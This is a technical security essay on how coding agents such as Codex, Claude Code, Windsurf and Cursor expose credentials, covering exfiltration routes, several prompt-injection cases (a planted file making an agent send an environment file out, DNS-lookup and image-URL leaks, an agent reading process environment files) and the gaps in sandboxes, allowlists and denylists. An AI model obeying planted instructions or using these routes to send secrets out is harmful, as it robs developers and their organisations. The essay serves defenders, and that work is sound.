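The first disclosure goes to a company the user has chosen, usually under terms that limit what it may do with the data, often by restricting storage. According to WitnessAI's *Windsurf Security*, Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a zero-retention mode that is on by default for team and enterprise accounts. This mode keeps code out of the company's logs and training data, but the cloud-hosted product still sends the code off the developer's machine.

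Another copy stays in the session transcript, which the harness keeps so that the user can return to the conversation. Cognition renamed its Windsurf editor in June 2026, according to Real Python's *Devin Desktop*. The editor's current agent, Devin Local, saves long command output in temporary files, which can hold further copies. These files accumulated until Cognition (2026) made the agent delete those older than seven days, a change it announced in November. When a user shares a conversation with their team, the agent removes secrets from the transcript before uploading it, according to Cognition's *Devin Local*, but it can remove only the secrets it recognizes.

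The distinction between the two disclosures is less clear when the secret belongs to someone else. A clinic that gave Dana's company a password may never have approved the model provider, so for the clinic the first disclosure is already exfiltration. The company can still respond to the first disclosure by checking the provider's terms and replacing the password at the next opportunity, but after the second it has to revoke the password at once.

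When a single command both reads a file and sends it, the contents reach the attacker without appearing in the agent's transcript. An investigator who searches the transcript for the stolen password will find nothing.

### Which component sends the data

A model only produces text, so another component has to send the stolen contents off the machine. Most controls monitor only one such component and don't detect transfers by the others.

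| Exit | What makes the transfer | What could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | The harness, which passes the call to the tool's server | An approval window that shows the full arguments |
| Web request by a command | The program the agent started | The sandbox and its proxy |
| Web request by a built-in tool | The harness or the provider's servers | The harness's permission rules |
| Image or link | The interface that displays the model's answer | The interface's list of trusted sites |
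| Name lookup | The operating system and the network's name servers | A filter or log on the name servers, or a sandbox that blocks lookups |
| Public issue, commit or log | Git, a hosting service's tool or a build server | A check on the destination, or a person who reviews the text before publication |

In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the stolen SSH key left the machine through a tool argument. Codex can ask for approval when a connected app's tool is marked as having side effects, and OpenAI says it always asks when a tool is marked as destructive. But a hostile server's author can omit these markings. Codex users can also have a second agent review approval requests, under a policy that covers exfiltration and searches for credentials. That agent reviews only actions that already need approval, so it doesn't check tool calls that need none.

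A request to read a web page can also send data, because the address can contain any text and the site's owner receives it. Codex's search tool normally answers from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI presents this as protection against planted text, but it should also prevent some leaks, since the attacker's site receives no request. If the user gives Codex full access to the machine, the search tool switches to live results by default.

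Images are harder to control because loading one doesn't involve a tool call. If the model's answer contains an image address, the chat window may load the image as soon as it displays the answer. *CVE-2026-14898 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes this flaw in the Codex desktop app for macOS. An attacker's planted instruction could make the model put an API key or source code into an image address, and the app would then send it to the attacker without the user clicking anything. NVD had no record of real attacks when it published the entry in July, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-14898* lists an app update that fixes the flaw. Links are less dangerous because they normally send nothing until someone clicks them.

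A name lookup can leak data before a program connects to a host. To get the host's numerical address, the program first sends the host's name to a name server. That server can forward the name to one run by the domain's owner, who can then read any stolen data included in it. A filter that examines only web traffic misses this exchange.

An attacker does not need a server to receive a stolen secret if the agent puts it in a public issue, commit or build log, where the attacker can read it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a partial control in the web version of Claude Code, where a proxy checks the destination of each push to GitHub, including the branch, before it attaches the real access token. This prevents the agent from pushing code to an attacker's repository, but a secret would still leak if the agent committed it to an approved branch that is public.

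### Two leaks from 2025

Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* demonstrated two of these routes in Windsurf's agent, then called Cascade. The attacker hid instructions in a source code file. When a developer asked the agent to analyze the file, it read the project's environment file and sent out the contents with a tool for reading web pages, which ran without the user's approval. In a second version, the data left when the interface loaded an image from an untrusted site.

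Embrace The Red reported both flaws to Windsurf on May 30, 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but didn't answer later questions. After about three months, Embrace The Red published the findings without the attack text. Windsurf then said it would work on fixes but gave no date.

It is unclear whether the company ever fixed Cascade. Its changelog for August to early December 2025 lists no fix for either flaw, though several entries mention only "minor improvements and bug fixes", which could include one. Devin Local has since become Cognition's primary local agent, according to the company's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop*. People may still be using Cascade in organizations that haven't disabled it.

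Devin's default mode addresses the first exit by asking the user for approval. Cognition's April 2026 documentation lists web requests among the actions that need approval, and in the November edition the agent still asks when no rule covers an action. In October 2026, Cognition fixed a fault that had kept the approval buttons from consistently appearing for some requests, including web fetches. Two other modes allow fetches without a prompt. One bypasses approval altogether, and the other relies on a sandbox to limit which sites the agent can reach. These approval rules don't establish whether the second exit is closed, because the interface can load an image without a tool call.

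Claude Code asked for confirmation before running most commands, but not for those on a list that Anthropic considered safe. That list was too broad, according to OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), the public advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-55284. An attacker who got text into Claude Code's context could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without prompting the user. The data left through DNS lookups, a technique that jmason.ie's *Claude Code* (2025) calls a classic exploit that the language model community has reinvented.

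Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4 and later forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update, so current installations are not affected. The same mistake is easy to make with any list of safe commands, because a command that changes nothing on the computer may still be able to send data from it.

### How a sandbox controls the network

Approval rules apply before a command runs, while a sandbox limits what the command can do as it runs, including anything its name doesn't suggest. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code's sandbox controls network access in three steps.

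The sandbox first blocks direct access to the network. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network space with no connection to the real network. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks all connections except the one to a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.

The proxy then compares the host name in each request with lists of allowed and denied hosts. Common tools such as npm and Git send their requests through the proxy. A program can't avoid the check by connecting directly, because direct connections fail even if the destination is on the allowlist. As a result, developers' database clients often stop working.

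A sandboxed program can't query an outside name server, and the proxy looks up a name only if the allowlist permits it. Sandboxed commands should therefore be unable to send data out through name lookups, as in CVE-2025-55284. The proxy also refuses a host name that resolves only to local addresses, including the cloud metadata service's address.

A proxy checks each host that a sandboxed command tries to reach against an allowlist, which starts empty. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code asks the user. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts a command needs, and a classifier reviews them together with the command. Its approval covers only that command. An organization can also set a strict list, which makes the proxy refuse all other hosts without asking. If a user runs Claude Code in the mode that bypasses permissions, sandboxed commands can reach any host that nobody has explicitly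 denied, unless one of the strict settings is on.

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. With fewer prompts, users may read each one more carefully. But a prompt about a new host shows the user only the data's destination, not its contents.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails because of the sandbox's restrictions, Claude may retry it without them. The user or a classifier normally has to approve the retry, unless an existing rule already allows the command. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Administrators can turn off both behaviors.

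### Defaults in Codex and Claude Code

The two products start from different settings.

| Default for local use | Codex, May 2026 | Claude Code, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | On | Off |
| Network access in the sandbox | None | Only through the proxy |
| Hosts on the allowlist | None | None |
| When a sandboxed command needs the network | Codex asks the user | Claude Code asks the user, or a classifier decides in auto mode |
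| Built-in web tools | Search uses a stored index | Permission rules apply |

Codex is stricter by default, but Claude Code can be stricter once developers change the settings. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox also turns on the proxy, with its empty allowlist. Turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access unless the developer also turns on a separate proxy. That proxy is off by default and permits only the outside hosts the developer adds. OpenAI's *Permissions*, a July 2026 guide to a newer settings system still in beta, advises adding host rules to most configurations that allow network access. A security team should therefore check for the proxy as well as the sandbox on any machine where someone has given Codex network access.

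### What an allowlist lets through

OpenAI notes that an allowed host isn't necessarily trustworthy. Many sites that developers need accept content from anyone. Anthropic warns that allowing a host as broad as github.com can create a path for exfiltration, since an attacker can have an account there too.

Vendors' own allowlists have mistakenly included domains that attackers can use. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describes how, until version 2.1.163, Claude Code's fetch tool approved every page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. This included repositories that attackers controlled. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a similar problem from 2025, when OpenAI's suggested allowlist for the web version of Codex included a Microsoft cloud domain on which anyone could rent a server. Listing exact hosts prevents some of these errors, but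 not when anyone can post content on a listed host.

By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check the host name but not the page, the account or the data. It can't distinguish a developer's ordinary upload to GitHub from one that sends a stolen key to an attacker's account. The proxy also gets the host name from the program making the request, and Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may be able to misuse this to reach hosts that aren't on the allowed list.

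A company that needs a stronger check can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. That proxy has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's host rules and approval prompts no longer apply to traffic that passes through it. Claude Code's own proxy has an experimental decryption setting, but it is for masking credentials and doesn't add content inspection.

Claude Code's list of allowed hosts for sandboxed commands doesn't restrict its fetch tool, which runs outside the sandbox. In Codex, host rules for commands likewise don't cover app connectors or the browser. But if a Claude Code user permanently allows the fetch tool to read a documentation site, sandboxed commands can also connect to that site and send data there.

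Running the entire agent in a container or virtual machine with its own network allowlist puts these tools behind one boundary, but anything inside it can still be at risk. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can exfiltrate everything available in the container, including Codex's credentials.

### Why secret scanners miss some secrets

Some controls examine the data instead of the destination. A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials, then blocks them, removes them or raises an alert. A harness could scan a tool's output before adding it to the context, which would prevent the first disclosure. It could also scan outgoing text to prevent the second. Scanners work best on keys with a distinctive format, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of characters.

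Many credentials have no such format. Dana's database password could be any string a colleague chose. A scanner could flag every string that looks random, but code contains many harmless ones. A Git commit identifier, for example, is usually 40 hexadecimal characters long, and GitHub's access tokens had the same form until 2021. A scanner that is too strict raises so many false alarms that developers start to ignore it, but loosening it too much makes it miss real secrets.

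According to Anthropic's instructions for masking credential files, the user can write a pattern that marks the secret part of a file. If the pattern matches nothing, sandboxed commands can read the real file by default. Anthropic therefore recommends blocking the whole file when it might contain a secret that the pattern could miss.

A company can also have the scanner search for the exact values of its known secrets. This catches passwords with no special format, but only those that someone has listed. The list also becomes a valuable target.

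Even a scanner with a pattern for every known type of secret can miss a stolen one. A coding agent can write a program that transforms the text, and the recipient can reverse the change, so no finite set of patterns covers every form a secret can take. The scanner also has to check the route by which the secret leaves. One that checks commits doesn't inspect image URLs, which can also carry secrets, and one on the network can't read encrypted traffic unless something decrypts it first.

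Scanners are still useful against accidental leaks, such as a key an agent prints while debugging, and against attackers who don't disguise what they take.

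## Why lists of sensitive paths leave gaps

A secret scanner looks for credentials after the agent has read them. Most coding agents also let users block the agent from opening certain files, using deny rules in a settings file or an ignore file in the project. Both are denylists, which permit everything they don't name. A denylist protects a secret only if it names every place where the secret is stored and every tool that can read those places obeys it.

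### A grid of places and tools

Each combination of a place that holds a secret and a tool that can read it gives a coding agent one way to get the secret. For example, the agent can use the search tool to read the cloud credential file. A denylist covers a combination if it names the place and applies to the tool.

Suppose Dana's company writes a denylist for her laptop. Her six credentials are in 15 places, because some were copied into build logs, backups and the settings of other programs. Her agent can read files with four tools: a built-in file reader, a built-in search tool, shell commands and a local MCP server. That makes 60 combinations of place and tool. The list names 12 of the places and applies to every tool except the MCP server, so it blocks 36 combinations and leaves 24 open.

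| | Three tools the list binds | MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| 12 places on the list | 36 covered | 12 open |
| 3 places not on the list | 9 open | 3 open |

The list includes 80% of the places and applies to 75% of the tools, so it covers only 60% of the cells (80% × 75%). If the security team only added the three missing places, 15 cells would still be open, and if it only enforced the existing list on the MCP server, 12 would be.

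A thief needs only one open cell with a working credential in it, and an agent that is refused may try another tool, so covering 60% of the cells won't necessarily stop 60% of thefts. An open cell that leads only to an expired token does no harm, so the contents of the open cells matter more than their number.

The grid also grows if Dana connects another MCP server that keeps its credential in a new file. It then has 16 places and five tools, or 80 cells. The list still covers 36 of them, so its coverage falls from 60% to 45%.

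### How places go missing from a list

The three places missing from Dana's list are a build log, an environment variable and the settings file of a coding agent she installed last week.

The settings file didn't exist when the team wrote the list. Each new tool can store credentials in its own location. Attackers keep track of these locations, as the makers of the Mini Shai-Hulud worm did, so a defender who relies on a list has to add new ones as quickly as attackers do.

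Vendors' default lists help with the best-known files. According to Cursor's *Ignore files*, the editor by default ignores environment files, Git's internal folder and lock files, which record the exact versions of a project's dependencies. In 2025, Cursor also listed default patterns for common credential and key files. But vendors can't anticipate what a company will name its own password file.

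Path rules protect a location, so they don't cover copies of a file's contents that a program writes elsewhere. For example, a build log can contain a password from a file on the list. GitGuardian's analysis of infected machines showed that such copies are common.

A list of paths can't cover environment variables, cloud metadata services, or passwords already in the agent's context, because none of these are files. In Claude Code, users have to list variables separately from files. Anthropic notes that the variable entries affect only sandboxed commands, and offers another setting that removes credentials from the environment of every program the harness starts.

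A list of sensitive paths that omits environment variables can leave secrets exposed even when there is no attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the environment variables instead and leaked working passwords.

Omissions like these are hard to notice because the agent keeps working when a rule is missing. Developers complain about rules that block too much, since those stop something from working.

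### Rules that match a name or a command's wording

A rule also has to detect attempts to read a listed file. Many rules check only the file name in a tool call or the text of a command, not the read itself.

Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of the command the model writes against a pattern. Anthropic says that a deny rule of this kind covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Its deny rules for file paths go further, applying to the built-in file tools and to common shell commands that name a file, but they don't apply to a program that opens files by itself. If the agent runs a script, the harness receives the script's name but may never receive the name of the file the script opens.

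The shell column in Dana's grid therefore stands for every program on her laptop. The list may stop some of them and miss others, so 36 is a generous count of the covered cells. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) analyzed 1,709 command denylists from public GitHub projects. Of the lists that targeted a given file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% missed at least one command that could perform it, depending on the operation.

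Matching file names is also difficult, because a file can have more than one name. A symbolic link, for instance, is a folder entry that points to a file somewhere else. Claude Code checks both the path the agent requested and the file it leads to, and refuses the read if a deny rule matches either. Docker's agent similarly works out the real location before comparing the path with its ignore file.

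A rule can also fail because its author misunderstood the format. In Claude Code's sandbox settings, a path that begins with one slash starts at the root of the file system. In a permission rule, the same path starts at a folder that depends on which settings file the rule is in, and an absolute path needs two slashes. Someone who copies a path from one to the other may protect a folder that doesn't exist. Claude Code also accepts a path rule written for its search tool but never applies it, because searches follow the rules for reading. A project file called .claudeignore has no effect, despite its name.

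The names of ignore files cause similar confusion. Many projects have a .gitignore file that lists files for Git to leave out of version control. Cursor excludes those files from its context. Docker's agent hides them from listings and searches, but its file-reading tool can still open them.

Some teams enforce their lists with a hook that runs before each tool call. In Claude Code, a hook that crashes or times out normally lets the call go ahead. A policy hook with a mistyped path therefore blocks nothing (Soldani, 2026, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*). Users of recent versions can tell Claude Code to block the call when certain kinds of hook fail.

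A list of sensitive paths offers even less protection when it is written into an instruction file. Soldani distinguishes instructions, which only advise the model, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which enforce limits.

### Complete mediation

A list of sensitive paths would have to achieve what computer security calls complete mediation. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in 1975 among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes their definition: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

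On Dana's laptop, this means a check in all 60 cells and in every cell that a new tool adds. The checks can be in different programs. One mechanism can guard the file reader and another the shell, as long as every read goes through at least one of them.

In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) examined whether one working installation of Claude Code met this standard. Roy's research group uses the agent on software that simulates fluid flow. Some source files can contain unpublished or licensed models, which the agent must not read because their contents would then leave the machine. But the compiler, which turns source code into a program, has to read them, and the agent has to run the compiler.

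The installation protected these files with permission rules and a sandbox. Roy listed 15 routes by which a protected file's contents could reach the agent. (These are ways of reading one file, and have nothing to do with the 15 places on Dana's laptop.)

| What covered the route | Routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

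The sandbox covered nine routes and the permission rules only three, but removing the rules would have opened a route that the sandbox didn't cover. A container around the agent covered none, because the project inside it included the protected files.

Roy tried only two of the routes, with a decoy file, and the harness refused both. The other results come from the installed rules, Anthropic's documentation and Roy's reasoning about how the shell works, and nobody else checked them. The counts show where this installation lacked a check but don't measure how often an attack would succeed. Another researcher might also divide the routes differently.

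Over five weeks, Roy's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586, although it protected only two paths the whole time.

| Revision | Rules | New command names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | |
| First | 488 | 118 |
| Second | 540 | 13 |
| Third | 556 | 4 |
| Fourth | 586 | 0 |

The falling number of new names shows only that ordinary work had stopped revealing them, not that the list was nearly complete. The last revision fixed a different kind of gap. Fifteen commands were forbidden for one of the two protected paths, a folder, but not for the other, a single file. The script that produced the rules kept a separate command list for each path, and nothing compared the lists. Roy now generates all the rules from one inventory, which should prevent that mistake.

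More rules wouldn't solve the problem, because a rule that names a path applies to every program that opens the file. It can't allow the compiler and refuse the agent. An exception for the compiler doesn't help much, because the agent can start the compiler too. Roy concludes that the controls this harness gives ordinary users can't express the rule the group wanted.

### What vendors say about their own lists

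Claude Code's sandbox has "no built-in credential deny list", according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, so sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the user adds entries for them. Claude Code has a built-in list that covers its own settings and credential store, but within the sandbox that list blocks only writing.

The documentation also warns that a sandbox read rule doesn't stop the built-in file reader, which runs outside the sandbox. A permission rule that denies reading applies to both the file reader and sandboxed commands, because Claude Code adds the paths in its permission rules to the sandbox's configuration when the sandbox is on.

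| Rule for a credential file | Built-in file tools | Shell commands | Local MCP servers and hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read deny rule, sandbox off | Covered, on a best-effort basis | Covered only for recognized commands that name the file | Not covered |
| Read deny rule, sandbox on | Covered, on a best-effort basis | Covered for every program in the sandbox | Not covered |
| Sandbox read rule, sandbox on | Not covered | Covered for every program in the sandbox | Not covered |

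Anthropic says it applies these rules on a "best effort" basis to all the built-in tools that read files, including search. The last column is open in every row because local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. The sandbox's read rules also don't apply to a command that runs outside the sandbox, for example after the user approves a retry.

Users can easily choose the weaker sandbox entry, because a sandbox sounds like the stronger protection. The University of Vermont tells its staff that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. The university recommends a permission rule for any path the agent should never touch.

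In an organization, it also matters who can change the list. Developers can add entries that reopen a path in the sandbox unless an administrator locks this setting, but their own settings can't override a permission rule that the administrator deploys centrally. On a personal installation, a mod (a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code) can approve a call that a deny rule would block. By default, mods can't do this on a machine with centrally managed settings or in a session that uses a Team or Enterprise login.

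Cursor's current help page says its ignore file blocks the agent from the listed files, but terminal commands and MCP tools "may still be able to read ignored files". The 2025 version gave a similar warning and added that complete protection wasn't guaranteed, because language models are unpredictable.

A product's behavior can also differ from its documentation. In the forum thread *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, a user of a February 2026 version of Cursor reported that the ignore file blocked file reads and sometimes terminal commands, but that the built-in search tool could still read the files. This is one user's report, and Cursor may have changed the behavior since, but it suggests that a security team can't fill in the grid from the help page alone.

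Administrators can exclude files from GitHub Copilot's suggestions and chat answers. According to GitHub's documentation as of August 2026, content exclusion didn't work in the Edit and Agent modes of Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code and other editors. It also didn't apply to symbolic links or to repositories on remote file systems. Copilot could still receive information about an excluded file indirectly, such as type information that the editor supplied.

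GitHub's statements about Copilot CLI conflict. *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* says that the CLI doesn't support content exclusion, and Roy found that sentence still in GitHub's documentation on October 11. But *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) had announced on September 2 that both products now apply content exclusion policies for Business and Enterprise customers. The documentation page is probably out of date on this point. The announcement doesn't mention agent mode in editors or explain whether the policies also apply to programs that the CLI starts through the shell.

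### The Claude Code GitHub Action

In April 2026, Microsoft found a gap of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, even though Anthropic had anticipated hostile text. The action runs the agent inside a project's automated jobs, where it can review proposed changes or respond to issues. The job often receives its credentials, including an Anthropic API key, as environment variables.

Anthropic had protected the tool that runs shell commands. If people without permission to change the repository could trigger the job, the Action removed credentials from the environment of those commands and could also run them in a sandbox. If a planted instruction had then made the agent print its environment through the shell, the output would have contained no key.

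The file-reading tool had no such protection. It ran inside the agent's main process, which still had the credentials. Linux presents a running process's environment variables as a file, so a tool that can only open files can read them. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers planted an instruction in the kind of text that an outsider can post on GitHub. The agent opened the environment file and obtained the job's Anthropic API key. Depending on the job, the same method could have exposed other credentials, which the agent could then have sent out through a web request or a public comment.

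The team knew that environment variables hold secrets, since the Action removed them for shell commands, but it left them exposed through another route. The gap was also hard to see from outside. The researchers first had a model examine the running job for an hour, and it found nothing. They found the flaw only after giving the model the Action's source code and directing its analysis themselves.

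Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. The file-reading tool now always refuses to open a number of the files in which Linux presents information about running processes. This quickly fixed a known leak by adding to the denylist but, as Microsoft describes it, didn't put the tool under the same isolation as shell commands. Any other sensitive file that the tool can open still needs its own entry. Microsoft doesn't report any use of the flaw outside the laboratory.

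### What lists do well

A denylist is still worth having, partly because a developer can block the best-known credential files in a few minutes, without new software or changes to the way the project works. Roy's records also suggest that rules for protected files needn't cause much disruption. The harness refused 64 calls in seven weeks, and in 54 of these it rejected a whole chain of commands because of one part. Only four refusals were classed as involving a protected file, and none of the 64 interrupted ordinary work on those files. Most of the others came from rules about deleting things or working outside permitted areas. A team that edits its protected files every day would face more disruption.

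Lists are best at stopping accidents. An agent that opens a credential file while looking for a setting normally uses an ordinary tool and the file's usual name, so a short list can catch a large share of these reads even though it leaves most other routes to the files open. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns for commands as "guardrails against accidents", not as security against a determined program. A list also stops a planted instruction that asks for a well-known file in the obvious way, as several of the published attacks do. If the team logs refusals, an unexpected attempt to open a private key can alert it that something is wrong, but an agent that first finds a route the list doesn't cover triggers no alert.

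The list is much stronger when the operating system enforces it. The sandbox checks a read when a program tries to open the file, so the wording of the command doesn't matter, and the limit also applies to any program the command starts. This is why the sandbox covered three times as many of Roy's routes as the permission rules did. The list is also shorter, because one entry for a path replaces a separate rule for each command that might read it. Gaps remain where the list omits a sensitive path or a tool runs outside the sandbox.

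A security team can check its own grid by putting a file with a fake password in a listed place and asking the agent to read it with each tool in turn. If the fake password appears in the answer, the cell for that tool and place is open. A refusal is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the rules stopped one attempt. The agent has to run the shell commands in this test itself, because commands that the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

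When the operating system strictly enforces a denylist, it also blocks programs that need the credential for legitimate work. If the sandbox hides Dana's SSH keys, Git may be unable to connect to a server that requires them. She can exempt Git's network commands from the sandbox, but they then run with her full access. A denylist can only hide a credential from a program or expose it, but some of the agent's work requires using a credential that the agent should never see.

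## Protections that do not depend on naming every secret

The denylist on Dana's laptop missed three places because nobody had thought of them. An allowlist, which lists only what the agent may read, avoids this problem because a new credential file stays off limits until somebody allows it. Other protections keep credentials away from the agent, or let it use them without seeing them. Approval prompts and classifiers instead depend on a person or a model detecting a theft in progress.

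### Reading by allowlist

The "workspace-only" example in OpenAI's guide to Codex permission profiles denies access to the whole disk, then reopens the workspace and a minimal set of system folders that common tools need. The operating system enforces the profile on local commands, and Codex refuses to run a command if the platform can't enforce the profile.

Claude Code has a setting that blocks reads outside the working directories. With it on, the built-in file tools refuse outside paths in every permission mode, including the one that bypasses permissions. Sandboxed commands also lose access to the home directory and other directories that hold user files, with some exceptions. The protection is weaker for shell commands that run without the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code asks the user before running a recognized file-reading command on an outside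 path. A script that opens files itself may not trigger that question.

On Dana's laptop, a read allowlist would protect one of the three places that the denylist missed. The agent couldn't read the new agent's settings file, which is in her home directory, even though nobody listed it. It could still read the build log in the project folder, and the allowlist wouldn't cover the environment variable because it isn't a file. The project environment file with her model-provider key is also inside the allowed area, so OpenAI's examples add a deny rule for environment files within the workspace. This rule is also a denylist, but it covers a single folder whose contents the team knows. On Linux and Windows, Codex looks for matching files before the sandbox starts and may search only a set number of folder levels, so the rule can miss a deeply nested file.

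The main drawback is that many tools keep their settings in the home directory. A package manager may need a file that contains both the company registry's address and the token for publishing to it. Dana can let the agent read that file, which exposes the token, or give it a separate settings file without the token. The second option is safer but takes more work for each tool.

Neither product applies these limits to local MCP servers. Codex also ignores permission profiles if any loaded settings file still selects one of the older sandbox modes, unless an administrator has centrally restricted which profiles users may choose. A team can therefore write a profile that never takes effect. Running the fake-password test on a file outside the workspace would reveal the mistake.

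### Isolating the whole agent

Running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine also isolates the tools that run outside the command sandbox. A container has its own files and network settings but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it harder for a program inside to break out.

| Approach | Where the agent runs | What to check |
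|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime | On the host, with limits on the whole process | Which credential files it can still read |
| Container | In a container, with the project mounted inside | Other mounted folders, tokens and network rules |
| Virtual machine | On a separate kernel | Shared folders, tokens and network rules |
| Cloud session | In a virtual machine that Anthropic manages | Which repositories it can reach |

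The boundary prevents credential theft only if it contains no valuable credentials. If Dana mounts her home directory so that her tools work as usual, a hijacked agent can read the same files as before. Credentials can also accumulate. OpenAI's example container for Codex keeps command history and Codex's configuration between sessions, so a password that someone types on Monday may still be there on Friday.

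Leaving out every credential is hard because the agent has to log in to the service that runs its model. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for companies that build their own agents, recommends using a key that can only connect an environment to the service. Code that the agent writes can read this key, but the company building the agent keeps its more powerful application key outside the environment. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the proxy that holds the user's real GitHub token likewise issues only a more limited credential for use inside.

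Isolation also requires someone to keep the container's tools up to date, and it makes programs on the developer's own computer harder for the agent to use. A company can't rely on publishing a recommended container, because Claude Code will run without it. Anthropic suggests using device management software to stop developers from installing the agent outside the container.

Even in a container without credentials, a hijacked agent can alter the project. If it changes a build script that Dana later runs on her laptop, the script will have her full access and can reach the credentials the container kept from the agent. The sandbox runtime has a similar weakness, since a session that can write to Claude Code's configuration could add a hook that runs without limits at the next launch. Anthropic tells users to deny writes to those paths and, after an unattended run, to review whatever remained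 writable.

### Credential masking

Dana's agent sometimes needs her code-hosting token, for example to open a pull request. Credential masking gives the agent a placeholder and inserts the real secret only into approved requests, at a point the agent can't reach. Claude Code's sandbox can do this in five steps.

1. Dana's settings name the environment variable that holds the token and the host that may receive it.
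2. When a sandboxed command starts, Claude Code gives it a placeholder, which changes from session to session.
3. The command puts the placeholder in its request and sends the request to the proxy.
4. The proxy checks the host against the network allowlist and decrypts the request. If the host is also approved for this token, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value.
5. The hosting service receives the real token and accepts the request.

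If a planted instruction makes a command print the variable, only the placeholder enters the context, so the token doesn't reach the model provider or the session transcript. If the command sends the variable to a host that isn't approved for it, the recipient gets only the useless placeholder, or nothing if the proxy refuses the connection.

Masking doesn't stop a hijacked agent from using the token. The agent can still delete a branch or read a private repository through the approved host, so the token's permissions matter as much as before. If Dana leaves out the list of approved hosts, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every host on the network allowlist.

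The protection covers only sandboxed commands. Claude Code's built-in file reader can open a masked credential file unless a permission rule forbids it, and a command that runs outside the sandbox gets the real value. Developers may need to run some commands that way. On macOS, for instance, GitHub's command-line tool may reject the sandbox's encrypted connections, and Anthropic suggests running the tool outside the sandbox with its stored credentials.

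Masking also requires the proxy to read and rewrite each request, which it can do only with an experimental decryption setting. Without that setting, the placeholder goes to the service unchanged and the login fails, but no secret is exposed. Clients of Amazon's cloud service sign each request with the secret, so the proxy has to sign it again with the real key, and it can't do this for some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads. For credential files, masking works only on Linux and in the Linux environment on Windows. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the whole file instead.

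Masking doesn't work for two of Dana's credentials, the database password and the SSH private key. Database clients usually can't use the sandbox's proxy, so the agent still needs its own limited database account. An SSH private key is never sent in a request, so the proxy has nothing to replace.

Claude Code lets only the user or an administrator turn masking on, not a repository's own settings. Masking entries specify where the proxy sends a real credential, so a hostile project that could add them could approve its own server.

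### Removing secrets and limiting tokens

Codex cloud avoids part of the problem by dividing each job into two phases. During setup, scripts can use the network and the secrets the user has configured, for example to install a private software package. The system then removes those secrets before the agent starts work, so a planted instruction that the agent reads can't make it reveal them. By default, the agent also has no internet access.

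The drawback is that the agent can't later do anything that needs the secret, such as run a test against a protected database or download another private package when it discovers a missing dependency. Whoever writes the setup script has to predict these needs.

Secrets can also survive the removal if the setup script writes them into a settings file or a build log, because deleting the original variable doesn't delete the copy. The separation protects against a hijacked agent, but malicious software that runs during setup can still steal the secret before the agent starts, which is how worms such as Shai-Hulud work.

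When the agent does need a credential, a short-lived token with narrow permissions limits the damage if it is stolen. Suppose Dana replaces her code-hosting token, which can read and change 30 private repositories for the next nine months, with one that can read a single repository for an hour. In the earlier example, the thief had access to all 30 repositories for ten days before the company noticed. With the new token, a thief could read one repository for at most an hour.

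The shorter lifetime doesn't prevent the theft, because an automated attacker can copy a repository in minutes, or may keep requesting new tokens through the agent. Narrow permissions help in both cases. Microsoft recommends giving each token only the permissions its job needs and using a separate key for every workflow and environment. The company can then revoke one key without stopping everything else. More keys mean more administration, so this works best when a service issues them automatically.

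### The Rule of Two on a build server

Meta's Rule of Two, which Microsoft recommends for automated GitHub workflows, would let an unsupervised agent do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access sensitive data or systems, and act externally.

Suppose Dana sets up an agent for her free calendar library. Whenever someone opens an issue, the agent reads it, adds a label, posts a reply and tries to fix the bug. The same job holds her package-registry token because it also publishes new releases. Anyone with a GitHub account can write to the agent, and it has all three abilities. Dana can remove any one of them.

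| Ability removed | Change to the job | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent reads only text by the project's maintainers | Reports from strangers wait until a maintainer rewrites them |
| Sensitive access | The job holds no secrets that the agent can reach | The agent can't publish releases or test against private services |
| Outward action | The agent writes a draft that only maintainers can see | Replies and fixes wait for a person |

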